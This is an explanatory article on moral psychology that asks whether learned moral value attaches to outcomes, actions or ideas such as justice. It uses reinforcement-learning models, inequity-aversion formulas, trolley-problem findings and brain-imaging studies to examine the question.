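# What moral values are attached to: states, actions or abstract ideas such as justice

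## What it means to attach value to something

Moral psychology is the study of how people come to judge some things good or right and others bad or wrong. People learn many of these judgments, and researchers disagree about what the learned goodness or badness attaches to. Some think it attaches to states of the world, such as one person having much more than another. Others think it attaches to actions like lying or hitting, or to rules and ways of deciding. Still others think people can come to value abstract ideas such as justice. Much of the recent debate among philosophers and psychologists uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a body of theory in computer science, psychology and neuroscience about how an agent learns what to do from rewards and punishments.

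### Ten tokens, two workers

Suppose an overseer has ten tokens to divide between two workers who have done the same work equally well. The overseer might give five to each, or choose to give eight to one and two to the other for no reason related to the work. Or the overseer might toss a fair coin to decide which worker gets the eight.

Someone who attaches value to states judges a division by who ends up with what. If they value equal holdings, they will consider the even split good and both 8/2 divisions equally bad, because the same workers end up with the same numbers of tokens in both. But valuing states does not require valuing equality. Someone who only wants workers to have as many tokens as possible will rank all three divisions equally, since the total is always ten.

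If people attach value to actions, the coin toss matters. Favouring one of two equals is a different act from tossing a coin, so a person can condemn the overseer who chose the 8/2 split and excuse the overseer who tossed a coin for it. The psychologist Cushman (2013) bases a theory of moral judgment on the idea that people value some actions directly, as well as outcomes. Ayars (2016) describes this as a contrast between "targets for valuation".

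A person who cares about rules and procedures will want to know how the overseer decides such cases in general. The rule "Divide equally after equal work" forbids both 8/2 divisions. "Give equals an equal chance" permits the coin toss, because before the toss each worker can expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 tokens, the same as from an even split. Even someone who favors lotteries might object that people usually draw lots for things they cannot divide, and tokens are easy to divide.

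The remaining person values justice and sees each division as an instance or a breach of it. The philosopher Julia Haas has argued that minds evaluate what they attend to. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI*, which presents this work, lists equality and justice alongside food and fire among the things a mind might attend to.

What such a person will say about the coin depends on what they mean by justice. If they mean a just distribution of final holdings, the coin's 8/2 is unjust. If they mean a just procedure, a fair coin is about as impartial as a procedure can be. If they mean desert, shares should match what people have earned. The workers here earned the same, so the even split is just, but if one had done four times the work, 8/2 would be just instead. People also call institutions just or unjust, and in that sense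 the three divisions may matter less than why one overseer controls the tokens and whether the workers can appeal. Two people who both say they want justice can therefore disagree about the coin without either being confused.

Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to the even split. The two 8/2 divisions separate the views because they have the same outcome but came about in different ways.

### Reward and learned value

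Reinforcement learning starts with an agent in an environment. A *state* is the situation as the agent represents it at a given moment. For the overseer, it is ten undivided tokens and two workers who have done equal work. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do in that state. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, uses a textbook definition of actions as "any decisions we want to learn how to make", including mental ones. A *state-action pair* is a particular action taken in a particular state. Giving 8/2 after equal work and giving 8/2 after very unequal work are different pairs, so an agent can find one bad and the other good. The *outcome* is the state that the action leads to, here the workers' final holdings. A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, such as "after equal work, split evenly".

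*Reward* is how desirable something is to the agent in itself, apart from what it leads to. *Learned value* is the agent's estimate of all the reward still to come. "Reward" and "value" mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech, and Haas illustrates the difference with a cup of coffee. Grinding the beans is almost certainly not rewarding, and May, Workman and colleagues add in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* that it may even be annoying. It is still valuable because it is a step towards drinking the coffee, which is rewarding.

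The mathematics makes the same distinction. An agent at work in the world collects a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. It aims at their expected sum, with later rewards counting for less:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the expected (average) amount, given the agent's uncertainty about the world and its own later choices. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Collins (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that agents can estimate this sum from two starting points. V(s) is the total future reward the agent expects from state s. Q(s,a) is the total it expects from taking action a in state s. Both depend on the policy the agent will follow afterwards.

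If drinking the coffee has a reward of 10, grinding the beans has a reward of −1, γ is 0.9, and drinking directly follows grinding, then the value of grinding is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is high even though the act is unpleasant. If the policy changes so that the agent grinds the beans and then throws them away, the value of grinding drops to −1, although the act itself is the same.

### How a value changes with experience

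An agent does not begin with correct estimates. In the simplest learning rule it compares the reward it got with the value it had stored, and moves the stored value part of the way towards the reward:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The bracketed term is the *prediction error*, the gap between what happened and what the agent expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the agent closes each time.

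Suppose an overseer has never given an 8/2 split and has no feeling about it, so Q = 0. The overseer tries one, and the worker with two tokens makes a scene that the overseer finds very unpleasant (r = −10). With α = 0.5, the new value is 0 + 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5. The overseer does it again, with the same result, and the value falls to −5 + 0.5 × (−10 + 5) = −7.5. A third scene would lower it to −8.75. Each step is half the size of the one before because each scene is less of a surprise.

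Cushman points out that this rule is convenient because the agent keeps something like an average of past rewards without remembering any of them. Recent experience weighs more than old experience, which helps when the world changes. But the number −7.5 does not record why the split was bad, which matters a good deal for morality. The number would be the same whether the overseer had suffered from the shouting, from pity for the worker or from a bad conscience.

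So far the rule covers only rewards that arrive at once. Grinding beans pays off later, and to deal with delay the agent must count the value of its next position as part of what it has just gained. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives the standard formula, known as Q-learning:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

The new term, max Q(s′,a′), is the value of the best action a′ available in the next state s′. With the same coffee numbers, α = 0.5 and every value starting at zero, grinding gives a reward of −1 on the first morning and leads to a state where no action has any value yet, so its value falls to −0.5. The agent then drinks the coffee, and the value of drinking rises to 5. On the second morning, grinding leads to a state where drinking has a value of 5, so the value of grinding rises to −0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.5) = 1.5. Over many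 mornings it approaches 8.

Value spreads backwards in this way through chains of any length. If D brings a reward, C becomes valuable because it leads to D, then B because it leads to C. In Cushman's account, an agent that learns this way treats the early steps as good in themselves, without knowing what they lead to.

### Pavlovian, model-free and model-based systems

Psychologists and neuroscientists commonly distinguish at least three systems that produce behaviour in animals and people. May and colleagues describe all three in relation to moral judgment.

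The Pavlovian system produces roughly hard-wired responses, such as approaching food or licking water. "Pavlovian" here refers to the unlearned part of Pavlov's experiment, the dog salivating at food, rather than the learned salivating at a bell that most people associate with him. These responses barely adjust to results. Chickens, for example, will keep pecking for hundreds of trials at a feeder that never gives them a seed.

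The model-free system learns a value for each action in each state, through updates like those above, and favours the action with the highest value. It does not represent what an action will cause, so it is fast and needs little computation, but it adapts slowly when circumstances change.

A model-based system represents how actions lead to results. The agent works through a tree of possible actions and their results, as a chess player does when thinking three moves ahead, and picks the branch with the highest total value. It can revise its choice as soon as it learns something new about the world, but the computation required grows fast with the number of options. Cushman compares choosing a mortgage, where a few numbers determine the best choice, with choosing a house, where so many qualities interact that nobody can reason through all of them.

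Recordings of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, are evidence that brains do something like model-free learning. Experimenters gave macaques juice after a visual cue. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the cue reliably predicted the juice, they fired at the cue and no longer at the juice, which matches the pattern of prediction errors in Q-learning. Cushman reports equivalent patterns in people who receive social rewards, such as approval for giving to charity, and takes this as a reason to expect the same mechanism in moral life. Collins is more cautious about how widely the theory applies. Dopamine appears to signal more than prediction errors, and in experiments the effects of other processes, such as working memory, can be mistaken for reinforcement learning.

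The systems also train one another. In some of the experiments that Cushman reviews, a person picks option A, gets nothing, and then learns that B would have paid. Signals in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, track both the missed reward and the real one, and they predict what the person chooses next. Advice and seeing others rewarded or punished seem to work similarly. An overseer could therefore have a strong aversion to 8/2 splits without ever having made one.

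### The rat that was no longer hungry

The classic way to tell model-free from model-based behaviour is the devaluation test. Experimenters keep a rat hungry and train it to press a lever for food. They then take it out of the apparatus, feed it until it shows no more interest in food, and put it straight back. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again. It no longer wants the food, but it has learned to attach value to pressing the lever, and being fed did not change that value. A model-based learner would connect the lever with food, recognise that it does not want food, and not press. Under other conditions rats behave more like this, and Cushman concludes that rats, like people, have both types of mechanism.

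The interpretation is less settled than the experiment. Researchers broadly agree that some behaviour is habitual and rigid, while some is flexible and sensitive to outcomes. But Collins reports growing evidence that the model-free and model-based labels do not divide the underlying processes correctly. Continued pressing shows that a rat's behaviour no longer depends on the outcome, but not that its brain computes the equation.

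Suppose the overseer divides tokens between two workers, and learned to avoid 8/2 splits because the worker who got less always complained. The tokens then expire, and everyone knows they are worthless, so nobody would complain about any division. If the overseer still refuses to split them 8/2, they may be acting like the rat at the lever, or they may dislike unequal holdings for their own sake and have predicted the outcome accurately. The experimenters know what the rat's reward was because they supplied it, but what plays that role in a moral judgment is usually in dispute.

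### Three questions about what a person values

The question "What does the overseer value?" can be about what the overseer finds rewarding, where the overseer's learning has stored its estimates, or what the overseer cares about. Writers on the subject often conflate these questions, but answering one does not determine the answers to the others.

The theory allows almost anything to be rewarding. In Cushman's example of eating, the reward might be the outcome of having food in one's belly or the action of shovelling it into one's mouth, and either kind of learner could work with either kind of reward. The designer of an artificial agent decides what it finds rewarding, but in living creatures it is unclear where rewards come from. Haas discusses two possible sources, which could both be at work. Evolved mechanisms may turn sensations such as taste into pleasure. People may also form *setpoints*,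 target levels on some dimension that are rewarding to approach, as with someone who has resolved to finish graduate school. Haas takes no position on how rewards are assigned. The mathematics therefore allows for a person who finds equal shares rewarding in themselves, but it is not evidence that such people exist.

A reward can be attached to an outcome or an action, and where the learner stores its value estimates is a separate matter. In the token example, one overseer finds unequal holdings unpleasant to look at, which is a negative reward on an outcome. After enough bad experiences, this overseer may store a low value on the act of giving 8/2 and avoid it without picturing the holdings at all. Another overseer finds playing favourites unpleasant to do, whatever the result, which is a negative reward on an action. This overseer may still use model-based planning, foreseeing the temptation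 and asking a colleague to divide the tokens.

The same separation helps explain why people obey social norms. Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, describe the rival explanations in terms of reinforcement learning and sort them by which variable in a person's decision the norm changes. A norm of equal pay could make unequal pay unpleasant in itself, or it could make the overseer expect a reprimand for it. Years of reprimands could also teach the overseer to assign a low value to paying unequally, which would persist even after the fear of another reprimand had gone. The overseer would split the tokens evenly in all three cases, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from that behavior alone.

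Caring is the hardest of the three to pin down, because philosophers disagree about what it is to want something. Haas sets out the main options in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers. On one older account, wanting something means being disposed to act to bring it about. Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly instead hold that a person wants something for its own sake when their mind treats it as a reward. Haas prefers a broader theory, on which wanting something means attributing either reward or expected value to it. This theory also covers things people want only as a means, such as ground coffee beans. Oddly, though, it implies that the sated rat wants to press the lever, because the rat has stored a high value for pressing, even though it wants nothing that pressing could bring. Schroeder and Arpaly's account does not commit them to this. The same problem arises for an overseer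 who recoils from dividing worthless tokens 8/2. Whether that overseer cares about equality or merely has a habit depends partly on which theory of wanting is right.

Aronowitz thinks all such theories leave something out. The main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household, became an atheist and now rejects the dietary laws. Her feelings and stated opinions are secular, yet when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her former life, and that these values survive in how she divides up the possibilities before she weighs them. Even if this is only a leftover habit of sorting, as a sceptic could say, it affects what she does, since someone who asks "meat or dairy?" may end up with a different lunch from someone who asks "spicy or not?". Likewise, an overseer who first asks "equal or unequal?"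 faces a different problem from one who first asks "who will complain?", even if the same things please and upset them both.

### What is in fact valuable

These three questions are about the person doing the valuing, so answering them doesn't settle whether an even split is better than an uneven one. Cushman describes the reward function as a subjective mapping from events to inner states of pleasure and displeasure, and nothing guarantees that this mapping is a good guide to right and wrong. Suppose the overseer moves to a workshop where the managers object to equal shares and scold anyone who hands out five and five. With the same learning rate and unpleasantness as before, two scoldings take the value of the even split from 0 to −7.5, through the same learning process as for the 8/2 split.

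May and colleagues discuss the gap between how people form their moral beliefs and how they ought to form them. They think neuroscience, together with psychology and philosophical argument, can help show when moral judgment works well or badly. This might help a little in the workshop. Someone who finds out that their dislike of equal shares came entirely from being scolded has a reason to look at it again. But people also learn good moral habits from being scolded, so to show that the dislike is mistaken, the overseer would also need an argument about what the two workers are owed.

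## The view that moral value attaches to states of the world

On this view, people care morally about how things turn out, and they choose actions for the results they expect. Kindness, promises and even splits matter because of the states they bring about. The kind of learning that fits the view is model-based. As Cushman describes it, such a learner chooses actions by their expected value, which for an action a is

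V(a) = Σ P(o|a) × V(o)

where P(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, V(o) is the value of that outcome, and Σ means adding up over all the possible outcomes.

Suppose an overseer cares only about equal holdings and gives any 8/2 split of the tokens a value of −6. Tossing a coin to decide who gets the eight tokens then has a value of 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × (−6) = −6, which is as bad as picking a favourite. Many people will find that odd, but the overseer can reply that the worker left with two tokens can buy no more with them after a fair toss than after favouritism.

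### The case for outcomes

Some bad things are not caused by anyone. When an earthquake buries a village, people think it is bad that the villagers are trapped under the rubble, although nobody has acted wrongly or broken a rule. They also think it would be good to dig, and the natural explanation is that digging gets the villagers out. A volunteer who arrives after everyone has been rescued should be relieved, but would be disappointed if they valued digging for its own sake.

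Valuing outcomes also explains how people can judge the same act differently in different circumstances. Shoving a stranger is cruel on a railway platform but kind when a car is about to hit them. Someone who predicts the results can see this at once, even if they have never seen a shove save anyone from a car.

Some evidence suggests that people care about what happens to others, apart from any reward for themselves. In *Moral Learning* (2017), the philosopher Railton describes an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues with real money and small but real electric shocks. On the whole, adults paid more to spare a stranger a shock than to spare themselves one. Railton also discusses "independent vegetarians", children who from about the age of six refuse meat although their families eat it. They cite animal suffering as a reason more often than children from vegetarian families do. A learned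 habit of seeking approval is unlikely to explain their refusal, since their families set the opposite example.

Outcomes seem to matter early in life, too. May and colleagues report that children as young as four judge actions by whether they harmed or saved more people, regardless of intent. Intentions gain weight over the next few years. This fits the idea that concern for outcomes comes first, but it also means that older children judge by more than outcomes.

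### Lives and odds

If people choose actions by the formula above, their judgments should depend on both how good an outcome is and how likely it is. Shenhav and Greene (2010), in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms to Integrate Representations of Probability*, tested this with hypothetical emergencies. People in a brain scanner rated how morally acceptable it would be to sacrifice one life to save a larger group. The experimenters varied the group's size and the probability that its members would die if nobody acted. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Major moral decisions use general-purpose brain circuits to manage uncertainty* (2010), 34 people took part.

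Five deaths are expected both in a group of ten with a 50% chance of dying and in a group of five who are certain to die. Someone who only counts lives should therefore find it equally acceptable to sacrifice one person to save either group. Shenhav and Greene call the expected number of lives lost or saved the "expected moral value" of an action. In their brain scans, this quantity was tracked by activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, and in the ventral striatum. The right anterior insula, part of a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, tracked probability. Across participants, insula activity tracked how much a person's ratings depended on the odds, and ventral striatum activity tracked how sensitive the person was to expected moral value.

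These regions have a similar function when people choose between foods or sums of money. Greene told the Harvard Gazette that life-and-death decisions use the same basic mechanisms as deciding whether to buy an extended warranty for a new car.

Greene and Young (2020) note that people tend to treat the hundredth life saved as worth less than the first. They suggest that people may value lives using a mechanism that evolved for goods like food, which an animal needs less the more it has eaten. If someone values saving n lives at √n, then saving 25 people for certain is worth 5, and an even chance of saving 100 is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. This person is indifferent between the two, although the gamble saves twice as many people on average. They still value outcomes, but give each additional life less weight.

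The experiment is good evidence that people combine the size and odds of outcomes when they make moral judgments, but weaker evidence that they value only outcomes. Every case involved sacrificing one person, so someone who thinks this is wrong in itself could rate every case lower by the same amount. Their ratings would still rise with the number of lives at stake, and the constant reduction would be hard to detect.

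The location of the activity cannot settle this either. May and colleagues warn against inferring a mental state from activity in a region with many functions. They describe the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as a hub where the brain weighs gut feelings against other considerations, so a value signal there may already include a dislike of the act. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* similarly found that the value people put on human lives was related to activity in areas that earlier work had linked to empathy and aversion to harm. It suggests that this is because people assess the harm to the one person who may die because of their choice, as well as comparing the numbers.

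### Fairness as a fact about final shares

Outcomes differ in how equally people share something, as well as in how many people live. Economists have a simple model of people who care about how equal the shares are. It grew partly out of the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money with another, the responder. Both get their shares if the responder accepts and nothing if the responder refuses.

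*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) summarises experiments from several countries in which responders often refused low offers, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. The vast majority of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and almost none were below 20%. These results hold even when the stakes are rather high.

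Fehr and Schmidt explain the refusals by supposing that some people dislike unequal outcomes. For two people, the utility of person i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is what person i gets and xⱼ is what the other person gets. The second term is the displeasure of having less than the other, and the third is the displeasure of having more. At most one of these terms can be above zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because being behind bothers people more than being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. Someone with β = 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt think very implausible. They set no upper limit on α.

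Suppose the proposer keeps eight tokens and offers two. If the responder accepts, their utility is 2 − α(8 − 2) = 2 − 6α. If they refuse, both players get nothing and the responder's utility is 0. The responder therefore has higher utility from refusing when α is greater than 1/3. For example, a responder with α = 0.2 accepts, since 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, while one with α = 1 refuses, since 2 − 6 = −4.

For the proposer, an even split gives a utility of 5, and keeping eight gives 8 − 6β if the responder accepts, so a proposer prefers the even split for its own sake only if β is above 1/2. But a completely selfish proposer may also make a decent offer. A responder with α = 1 will refuse anything less than a third of the tokens, and a proposer who knows this has to offer at least that much. High offers alone therefore do not show that proposers care about fairness.

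In this model, fairness is a property of the final distribution and depends only on the two amounts. It makes no difference who made the offer, what else they could have offered, or whether a coin toss decided it. The responder refuses an 8/2 split because they prefer 0/0, and the model doesn't need to assume that they want to punish the proposer for greed.

Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions also matter to fairness, but left them out of the formula partly to keep it simple. An earlier model by Matthew Rabin includes intentions, but it applies only to games with two players. In other experiments, people have reacted differently to identical offers depending on how the offers came about, which the formula on its own does not predict. The formula also assumes that equality is the standard of fairness. That assumption is based on the laboratory, where participants arrive as equals and get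 their roles at random. If one of them had earned the money beforehand, a different division might seem fair.

Fehr and Schmidt's model has a further limit when an overseer divides tokens between two other people. Its players compare themselves with others but do not care about inequality among those others. With three people, the formula averages the two comparisons, so an overseer who holds no tokens gets −α(8 + 2)/2 = −5α from the 8/2 split and −α(5 + 5)/2 = −5α from the even one. The overseer is indifferent, so the model cannot explain why a bystander would object to 8/2.

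### Taking meals from children

Hsu, Anen and Quartz (2008), in *The Right and the Good*, studied people in the bystander's position. Their 26 participants first read short biographies of 60 children in an orphanage in Uganda. The experimenters credited each child with 24 meals, and the participants decided which children would lose some. In each of 18 trials, a ball moved across a screen towards a lever, and the participant had a few seconds to decide whether to switch it. One position took meals from one child and the other from two. The experimenters donated a total of $2,279 to the orphanage according to the participants' choices.

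In one trial, participants chose between taking 23 meals from one child and taking 26 from two others, 21 from one and 5 from the other. The first option loses fewer meals, while the second spreads the loss a little more equally, and 38% of participants chose the second. In another trial, the two children lost 13 meals each, which is more equal still, and 46% chose to take meals from them.

The researchers modelled these choices by giving each option a utility equal to the number of meals minus a weight w times the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality, and it is 0 when everyone has the same. For the meals taken away, it is about 0.67 when one child loses 23, 0.54 when two lose 21 and 5, and 0.33 when two lose 13 each. Comparing the first and last options gives

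−23 − 0.67w against −26 − 0.33w

so a person should accept the loss of three more meals for the sake of equality if w is greater than 9. The estimate for the group was about 7. At that weight, it is worth losing a little over two extra meals for two children to share a loss equally instead of one child bearing all of it.

The model fits individual choices less well. To prefer the 21/5 loss, a person would need a w of about 23, more than three times the group's estimate, yet 38% chose it. The model can explain those choices only by an extreme dislike of inequality or by chance, for which it has a separate term. Still, the participants did not own the meals and gained nothing from either option, so their choices are better evidence than those in the ultimatum game that people care about equality among others.

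The scans suggest that the brain tracks both inequality and the number of meals. Activity in the insula was related to the difference in inequality between the options, but not to the difference in the number of meals. Activity in the putamen, part of the striatum, was related to the number of meals, and activity in a third area was related to the two combined. Hsu and colleagues point out that such scans cannot show that the insula causes people to choose more equal options.

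Quartz went further in Caltech's announcement of the study, saying that "our basic impulse to be fair isn't a complicated thing that we learn". The experiment doesn't support that, because its design doesn't distinguish an inborn dislike of inequality from a learned one. The participants were 29 to 55 years old and had been praised and scolded over sharing for decades.

It is also hard to tell whether participants disliked the unequal state or disliked choosing it. In *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions*, Güroğlu, Will and Crone (2014) had people choose between equal and unequal splits of money. Choosing the unequal split was associated with activity in the front of the insula and two other regions, regardless of who gained. The researchers describe this choice as violating a fairness norm, but it also produces an unequal state.

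### Quick judgments from a model of the world

People often condemn an act immediately, without calculating its results, and sometimes even when it would save more lives. The standard examples are two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and most people approve of a bystander diverting it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, and most people disapprove, although the death toll is the same. Cushman argues that people have learned to attach a bad value to violent shoving and do not consider the results.

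Railton thinks that quick judgments can come from a rich model of the world. Native speakers notice at once when a sentence is ungrammatical because they have learned a great deal about their language that they cannot put into words. Even rats seem able to evaluate options they have never tried. When a rat that knows a maze reaches a junction, activity in its mental map traces the alternative paths ahead. While the rat rests, this activity can trace short cuts the rat has never taken.

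Railton argues that young children build similar models of people and have good reason to make these models impartial. A child whom an adult favours still needs to know that the adult plays favourites, because the adult's favourites can change.

Railton's main argument against stored values is that the reaction to Footbridge lasts. Someone whose cellar light is broken keeps flipping the switch at first, but the habit fades after a few weeks. Philosophers who have thought about Footbridge for years still feel that pushing is worse than pulling the lever. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the cellar habit fades only after the person repeatedly flips the switch and nothing happens. Philosophers get no similar feedback from thinking about Footbridge, since they don't push anyone, and in ordinary life shoving people still has bad results. May and colleagues also note that an unlearned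 aversion to harming people would be just as persistent.

Railton also tried out new cases on students. In Beckon, the large man is standing across the track and cannot see the trolley. If you beckon to him, he will step in front of it and die, and the five workers will live. In Wave, you can get the five off the track by waving, but a sixth person will see you, step onto the track and die. In Bus, a suicide bomber is running towards the closing doors of a crowded bus, and you can save five passengers by shoving a large man into the bomber, which will kill both. Railton asked the students whether one should do these things and whether they would trust a friend more or less after learning that the friend had done them.

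| Case | What the person does | Should do it | Would trust them more | Would trust them less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Pulls a lever | 85% | 26% | 18% |
| Footbridge | Pushes a man | 41% | 0% | 78% |
| Wave | Waves | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Beckon | Beckons | 42% | 0% | 79% |
| Bus | Pushes a man | 70% | 41% | 20% |

Beckoning and waving are almost the same movement, but the students judged them very differently. They also accepted a deadly push in Bus that most of them rejected in Footbridge. A negative value stored for the act of pushing cannot explain these judgments. Railton suggests that the students were modelling what kind of person could bring themselves to do each thing. Although 41% thought one should push the man in Footbridge, none would trust a friend more for having done it.

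These were informal classroom polls of about 30 to 45 students, who saw the results of earlier votes, and Railton does not present them as a substitute for experiments. Bus also differs from Footbridge in many ways. A defender of stored values can say that the students had learned to condemn luring someone to their death, which happens in Beckon but not in Wave. This reply depends largely on how finely the learner divides up situations, since a state-action pair includes the situation as well as the movement.

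Railton also found that one judgment changed quickly. At first, only 38% of students wanted self-driving cars to swerve into a wall and kill the rider to save five pedestrians. Railton then asked whose point of view they had imagined, and most said they had pictured themselves in the car. When they voted again, 57% were in favour, and a week later 63% were. A flexible model would produce this kind of change when people consider a case from another point of view.

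If Railton is right, the speed of a moral judgment is not evidence that people value acts instead of outcomes. This only partly supports the state view, because the students seem to have been evaluating people's characters as well as the number of deaths. Someone who values states could reply that a society full of people willing to push would be a worse place to live, and Railton says something similar. But this reply includes much more than the number of deaths in an outcome, which raises the worry that one could rewrite any moral view as a ranking of outcomes.

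### What is good for its own sake

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing has intrinsic value, or value for its own sake. Roderick Chisholm, in *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986), and Michael Zimmerman, in *The Nature of Intrinsic Value* (2001), hold that states of affairs have it, such as Ann's being happy. On this view, pleasure is good in the sense that someone's being pleased is good. One attraction of the view is that it helps avoid counting the same good three times, which would be easy to do if Ann, her happiness and the fact that she is happy were separate goods.

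Elizabeth Anderson objects in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value persons, animals and things before they value states of the world. They do so by loving, respecting or admiring them, and she thinks it makes sense to care about most states of affairs only because of the people and things in them. For example, I want my friend to recover because I care about my friend. Similarly, loving a child doesn't mean wanting the world to contain as many loved children as possible.

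In *A Distinction in Value* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that concrete things can be valuable for their own sake, using the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Someone may value the dress because it was hers, and not for anything they could do with it. A defender of states can answer that the value really belongs to the state of the dress having belonged to Diana. The two philosophers reply that this state matters because the dress does. Both sides can agree that someone should look after the dress, and disagree only about whether the dress's value explains the state's value or the other way round.

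This dispute is about what deserves to be valued, so settling it would not show what people do value, but it does suggest looking for attachment to particular individuals. Parents would refuse to exchange their child for another who was equally happy, although the total happiness would stay the same. Chisholm's view can accommodate this, since the state a parent values could be that this particular child is happy. But it is a problem for psychological models that only count lives or measure inequality, because they give the same result if two people change places. One participant in Hsu and colleagues' study reported favouring younger children, which the study's formula cannot represent.

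The philosophers' states of affairs are also broader than the states in reinforcement learning, because they include facts about what someone did, such as the fact that the overseer played favourites. So someone who thinks favouritism is bad in itself, whatever the workers end up with, can agree with Chisholm about intrinsic value and still deny that people judge a division only by its final shares.

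## The view that moral value attaches to actions

On the action view, people come to see actions as good or bad because of what has followed them in the past, and this affects their judgments even when the usual results are absent. Someone who objects to favouritism, whatever the workers end up with, may simply have learned that playing favourites is bad. When an overseer hands eight tokens to a friend, he does something that has led to tears and scoldings since nursery school. People may excuse tossing a coin because it has no such history.

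Cushman's 2013 theory is a detailed version of this view. Earlier theories, notably Joshua Greene's, explained moral conflict as a clash between emotion and reasoning. Cushman objects that each side needs both. Knowing that five lives are more than one doesn't move people to act unless they also care about the five. And someone who recoils from a killing must first have worked out facts such as who touches whom and whether the plan depends on the victim's death. Cushman therefore distinguishes the two sides by what they assign value to. A model-based system assigns value to outcomes, and a model-free system stores values for actions.

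### Pushing people and flipping switches

The two versions of the trolley problem, Switch and Footbridge, show how these systems differ. A model-based learner represents each version as a decision tree with two branches, one ending in five deaths and the other in one. If it values lives above all else, and values them equally, it will choose the single death in both versions. Cushman adds that it need not value lives this way. A learner that cared more about the law or its reputation could use the same tree and refuse to sacrifice the one person.

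The model-free system has only a value for pushing a person, with no decision tree. This value is low because pushing has led to crying and punishment on the playground and to bad outcomes in films. Flipping a switch has no such history, so the model-free system contributes little in Switch, but in Footbridge it disagrees with the model-based system. This would explain why most people accept the killing in Switch and reject the one in Footbridge, and why Footbridge feels like the harder choice.

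Cushman uses the same idea to explain why people usually think poisoning someone is worse than withholding the antidote. Circuits deep in the brain promote or inhibit particular actions, so punishment mostly teaches people that an action is bad and seldom that doing nothing is good. An omission therefore triggers no automatic aversion, and people have to think about its results to condemn it. In a brain-imaging study by Cushman and others, people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly had more activity in regions linked to deliberate control, but the study found no such relation for harmful actions.

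Prohibitions on kinds of action are common outside trolley problems. Many people refuse to consider a market in human organs even if it would get more organs to patients. Religions forbid particular foods, and etiquette forbids swearing at the table. People also condemn what happens in a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and no regrets. When asked why, they look for a harm, and they often still condemn the act after admitting that there is none. Cushman suggests that people assign a negative value to the act itself and look for bad outcomes only when they have to justify their judgment. Cushman acknowledges that the example doesn't fit well with the idea that such values are learned, because the aversion to incest seems to have an evolved basis.

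### Why it matters where the value is stored

Cushman concedes that either kind of learner could work with rewards on outcomes or on actions, which may seem to refute the theory. If a child learns not to push because crying is horrible to hear, the child seems to care about an outcome.

According to Cushman, the two learners use different information when they choose. Suppose two people dislike hearing others cry and care about nothing else. The model-based learner avoids pushing because he expects a push to make someone cry. The model-free learner has heard crying after many pushes and now rates pushing itself as bad. If both see that the figure in front of them is a dummy, the model-based learner will push it readily, but the model-free learner will still hesitate.

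### Shooting a man with a fake gun

Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, tried something close to this. They asked volunteers to simulate hitting a research assistant's shin (a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg) with a hammer, smashing his rubber hand with a rock, firing a heavy metal replica gun in his face, cutting his throat with a rubber knife and smacking a baby doll against a table. The experimenter explained each act beforehand and stressed that it would hurt nobody. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third made similar movements without any pretend violence, such as hammering an imaginary nail or slicing a cardboard loaf.

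The researchers measured how far people's blood vessels tightened, which is a sign of negative stress. They calculated the resistance of the vessels as

resistance = 80 × mean arterial pressure / cardiac output

For an adult with a pressure of 90 and a heart that pumps 5 litres a minute, this is 1,440. The table gives the average change from each person's resting level.

| Group | Before the act | After the act |
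|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend harm | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless acts | +29 | −28 |

The difference appeared before anyone had performed or watched an act. While people were only thinking about the first act, resistance rose by about 90 in those who were going to perform it and by about 30 in each of the other groups. If the performers had been reacting to an imagined injury, the watchers should have reacted as strongly, since they could imagine the same injury.

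Something about doing the act evidently mattered, though it may not have been a stored value. Attacking a stranger in a laboratory could be embarrassing in a way that watching is not, and slicing cardboard does not control for that. The readings varied widely between people, and the researchers discarded about a third of the 108 volunteers' physiological data, mostly because of equipment faults, errors and implausible measurements. In questionnaires afterwards, performers and watchers reported similar increases in bad feelings.

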